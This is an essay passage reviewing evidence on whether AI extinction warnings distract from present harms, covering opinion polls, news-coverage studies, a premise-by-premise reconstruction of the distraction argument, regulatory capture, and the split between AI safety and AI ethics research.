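Reading five headlines once doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or jobs. But Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate the dangers, not to choose between them. A person can give both dangers 8 out of 10 and still find time to write to her senator about only one. The critics also worry about the effects of years of coverage, and they worry more about editors, funders and legislators than about people who fill in surveys. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what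 happens to institutions' agendas and funding. Hoes is also more careful than her article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

American polls give rough evidence about longer-term effects. Between 2023 and 2026, fear of extinction rose among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, while the share of adults expecting AI to lead to job losses also rose. This isn't the pattern we would expect if fear of extinction crowded out concern about jobs. It doesn't prove that one fear encourages the other, since heavy news coverage of AI could have raised both.

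Some campaigners complain of the opposite, that extinction doesn't hold the public's attention well enough. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about existential risk had not produced lasting public mobilisation. They think concern rises more when the subject is work, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for advocacy groups that want to mobilise people, and they wrote before the alarming summer of 2026.

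### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's launch and both of the 2023 letters. They found articles through GDELT, a database that tracks online news, and kept those from national outlets. An AI model, GPT-4o, then picked out the articles that described harm from AI, listed the harms and sorted them. This left 16,312 articles, and one article could fall into several categories:

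| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election manipulation, deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
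| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use, mining | 1.9% |

About 1,200 articles mentioned an existential risk, and more than three times as many discussed economic risks. Risks ranked in much the same order in every region. Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of articles in both Europe and the Middle East, the highest share, and in 6.7% of North American articles. The share was lowest in Africa, where 55.6% of articles covered societal risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), and environmental risks less often.

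Extinction was a minor theme by this count, but the count omits one of the subjects Gebru and her co-authors cared about most. GPT-4o was bad at recognising several kinds of risk, including one for power and social structure, so Allaham and colleagues left those out of the comparison. We therefore can't learn from their results whether newspapers neglected the concentration of power. The sample also has no articles from Latin America or from behind paywalls. The count pools almost three years of coverage, which would hide a surge in May 2023, and it gives a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a paragraph on page 20.

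*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by the same team, used the same database and period, with six countries and a different set of categories. In the United States, 37.3% of articles covered socioeconomic and environmental risks, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered AI systems' failures and limitations. This last category includes both extinction and ordinary faults. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots' crude guardrails, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about catastrophe and loss of control.

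The environment is the concern most likely to have been crowded out, since it received about a quarter as many articles as existential risk, but neither study gives evidence that coverage of extinction displaced it. Allaham and colleagues note that most expert assessments of AI risk also overlook the environment. Data centres had become an election issue in the United States by November 2026, only weeks after the most prominent extinction warnings so far.

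### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Effects on money and policy are harder to test, because nobody can rerun 2023 without the letters. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, therefore reconstructed the critics' reasoning as a formal argument and examined each step. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

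- hype about AI and investment in it increase
- technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- political leaders concentrate on laws about possible future AI

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

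Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times its 2022 level. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and think ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. They are probably right about 2023, but OpenAI's founding is harder for them to explain, because Elon Musk was already afraid of AI when he helped to launch the company. Still, more investment in AI doesn't have to mean less work on present harms, and some of the money could pay for that work.

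Swoboda and colleagues respond to the objection about executives' dominance by noting that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. They add that executives dominate policy in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. Critics can answer that AI companies have less reason to do this. According to the critics' arguments collected in *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), warnings of extinction impress investors and present the company as the only one that can save us. A tobacco company that exaggerated the risk of cancer would have lost customers, but an AI company may gain some by exaggerating what its models can do.

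Swoboda and colleagues see little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. One of their examples is from 2024, when Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. But a company's response to public embarrassment is weak evidence of what its lobbyists say in private. Their stronger example is that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would be odd for a company that wanted to draw attention to danger. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a version of the distraction argument, so companies may find it convenient to emphasise either present or future risks.

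The evidence on politicians is dated. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. California has since regulated frontier AI companies, but in Congress, fear of catastrophe has still influenced proposed bills more than enacted laws.

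The second premise depends on attention and money being fixed, so that more for one cause means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues reject this, citing steady search interest in AI ethics and continued grants to groups that work on present harms. But those groups might have gained even more without the extinction warnings, and grant trends can't rule that out. Swoboda and colleagues do acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and toxic material from training data, which might look useless to someone worried about extinction.

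They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", though "some" distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. Readers can check the argument for themselves, but most of its examples are single cases that favour their conclusion.

Part of the dispute is about whether the danger is real, because if it is, attention to it isn't a distraction. Price (2024) makes this case in *Big bang, low bar*, responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. AI researchers' median answer of 5% is 500,000 times higher,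 even if many of them were guessing.

This principle could justify almost any precaution if someone imagined a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Gebru and her co-authors would be unlikely to accept those numbers as evidence, since they regard the dangers as imaginary. They would consider even a little attention too much, so measuring headlines or grants will not settle the disagreement.

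### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it oversees, or another special interest, instead of the public. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that addiction and the loss of skills are overlooked risks of AI, compares capture to attempts by interest groups, including the AI industry, to influence AI rules.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which supports rules for frontier companies, concedes that a licensing system could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences. It also describes how the industry might capture regulators without anyone acting in bad faith. Governments need expert advice about the most advanced models, but many of the experts work for the companies that build them, and their advice may favour the industry.

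AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* finds this pattern in the agreements that the US AI Safety Institute made with developers in 2024, and criticises the government for being led by industry-centred expertise. But it also reports that much of the industry then fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review on the largest companies, and that Governor Newsom vetoed. If the companies had talked about catastrophe in order to get rules like these, they should have welcomed the bill. Critics can reply that the companies want to be seen asking for regulation without getting any. That may well be true of some of them, but the theory is hard to test because it explains both support for a bill and opposition to it.

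Companies can also use the language of present harms for the same purpose. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety evaluations and techniques for protecting privacy and limiting bias to influence the law against oversight. Deepak P. worries in *AI Safety* (2024) that exploitative AI may acquire a "veneer of safety". Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* blamed hype about AI, rather than fear of extinction, when the European Union weakened its rules on high-risk uses.

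The White House accord of September 2026 fits the critics' account better. Published descriptions of it don't mention jobs or discrimination, and it places a lighter obligation on the companies than any of the bills in Congress would. But the break-in at Hugging Face, a harm that had already happened, probably did more to prompt the accord than any prediction of extinction.

### Shared demands

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* disagrees with the critics, and recommends assuming that one worry about AI doesn't distract from others unless someone shows that it does. People alarmed by one danger of AI may pay more attention to the others, which would fit CBS News' finding that Americans who expected job losses were also gloomier about AI's other effects.

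The two camps have often made the same demands. The pause letter called for liability for harm caused by AI, and Gebru and her co-authors wanted companies to be accountable for what their systems produce. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, which criticises AI firms for "acting like the kings of their own kingdom", asks for testing before release and "bright line rules" against the worst abuses. The signatories of the Red Lines call also want bright lines, and several of the bills on catastrophic risk would require outside testing or review. The Pro-Human AI Declaration includes many such demands.

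People with different concerns about AI can use the same term for different work. Testing whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants requires different data and skills from testing whether a model can help design a virus. A law that requires "independent testing" without specifying which risks to test for would please both camps until they had to divide the budget.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly ignore each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used an AI model to score how far 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers engaged with the other field, and found that 95.4% didn't do so in any depth. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's approach outright, while 59 seriously tried to connect the two. The ethics papers were about four times as likely as the safety papers to be hostile. The exact figures are less reliable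 than the overall pattern, because the study's researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores, though agreement improved after they read the explanations given with them.

Yet the two fields share many problems, including opaque systems, misleading benchmarks, secrecy about training data and weak governance. The papers that tried to connect them were often about whose values an AI system should follow, which matters both for fairness and for keeping AI under control. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of research collaborations stayed within one field. So the two sets of worries could support each other more than they do.

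### Where the concerns compete

A summit has a fixed number of sessions and a testing centre has a fixed number of staff, so attention to extinction can leave less room for other concerns there than in a newspaper, which can print another article. At Bletchley Park in 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers defended this by saying that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms. Global dangers suit a global summit, but a union that wasn't at the summit couldn't be sure that the other bodies would listen to it.

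Concerns can compete even more directly in a legislature. The draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have added federal protection against loss of control, but it would also have overridden some state laws that protected against harms already happening. The revised bill avoided this trade-off, but it came only after wide opposition to the draft.

The charge of crowding out is most convincing in cases like these, where organisers or legislators have to leave something out. It looks wrong as a claim about public opinion, and the news studies give it little support. Nobody has shown that the warnings moved money away from present harms, although a modest effect wouldn't show up in the available figures. Capture is a real danger, but it comes from governments' dependence on the companies and would remain if nobody mentioned extinction again. Moving the discussion to other topics wouldn't be enough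 to give affected people a say either, as rights groups found at the Delhi summit.
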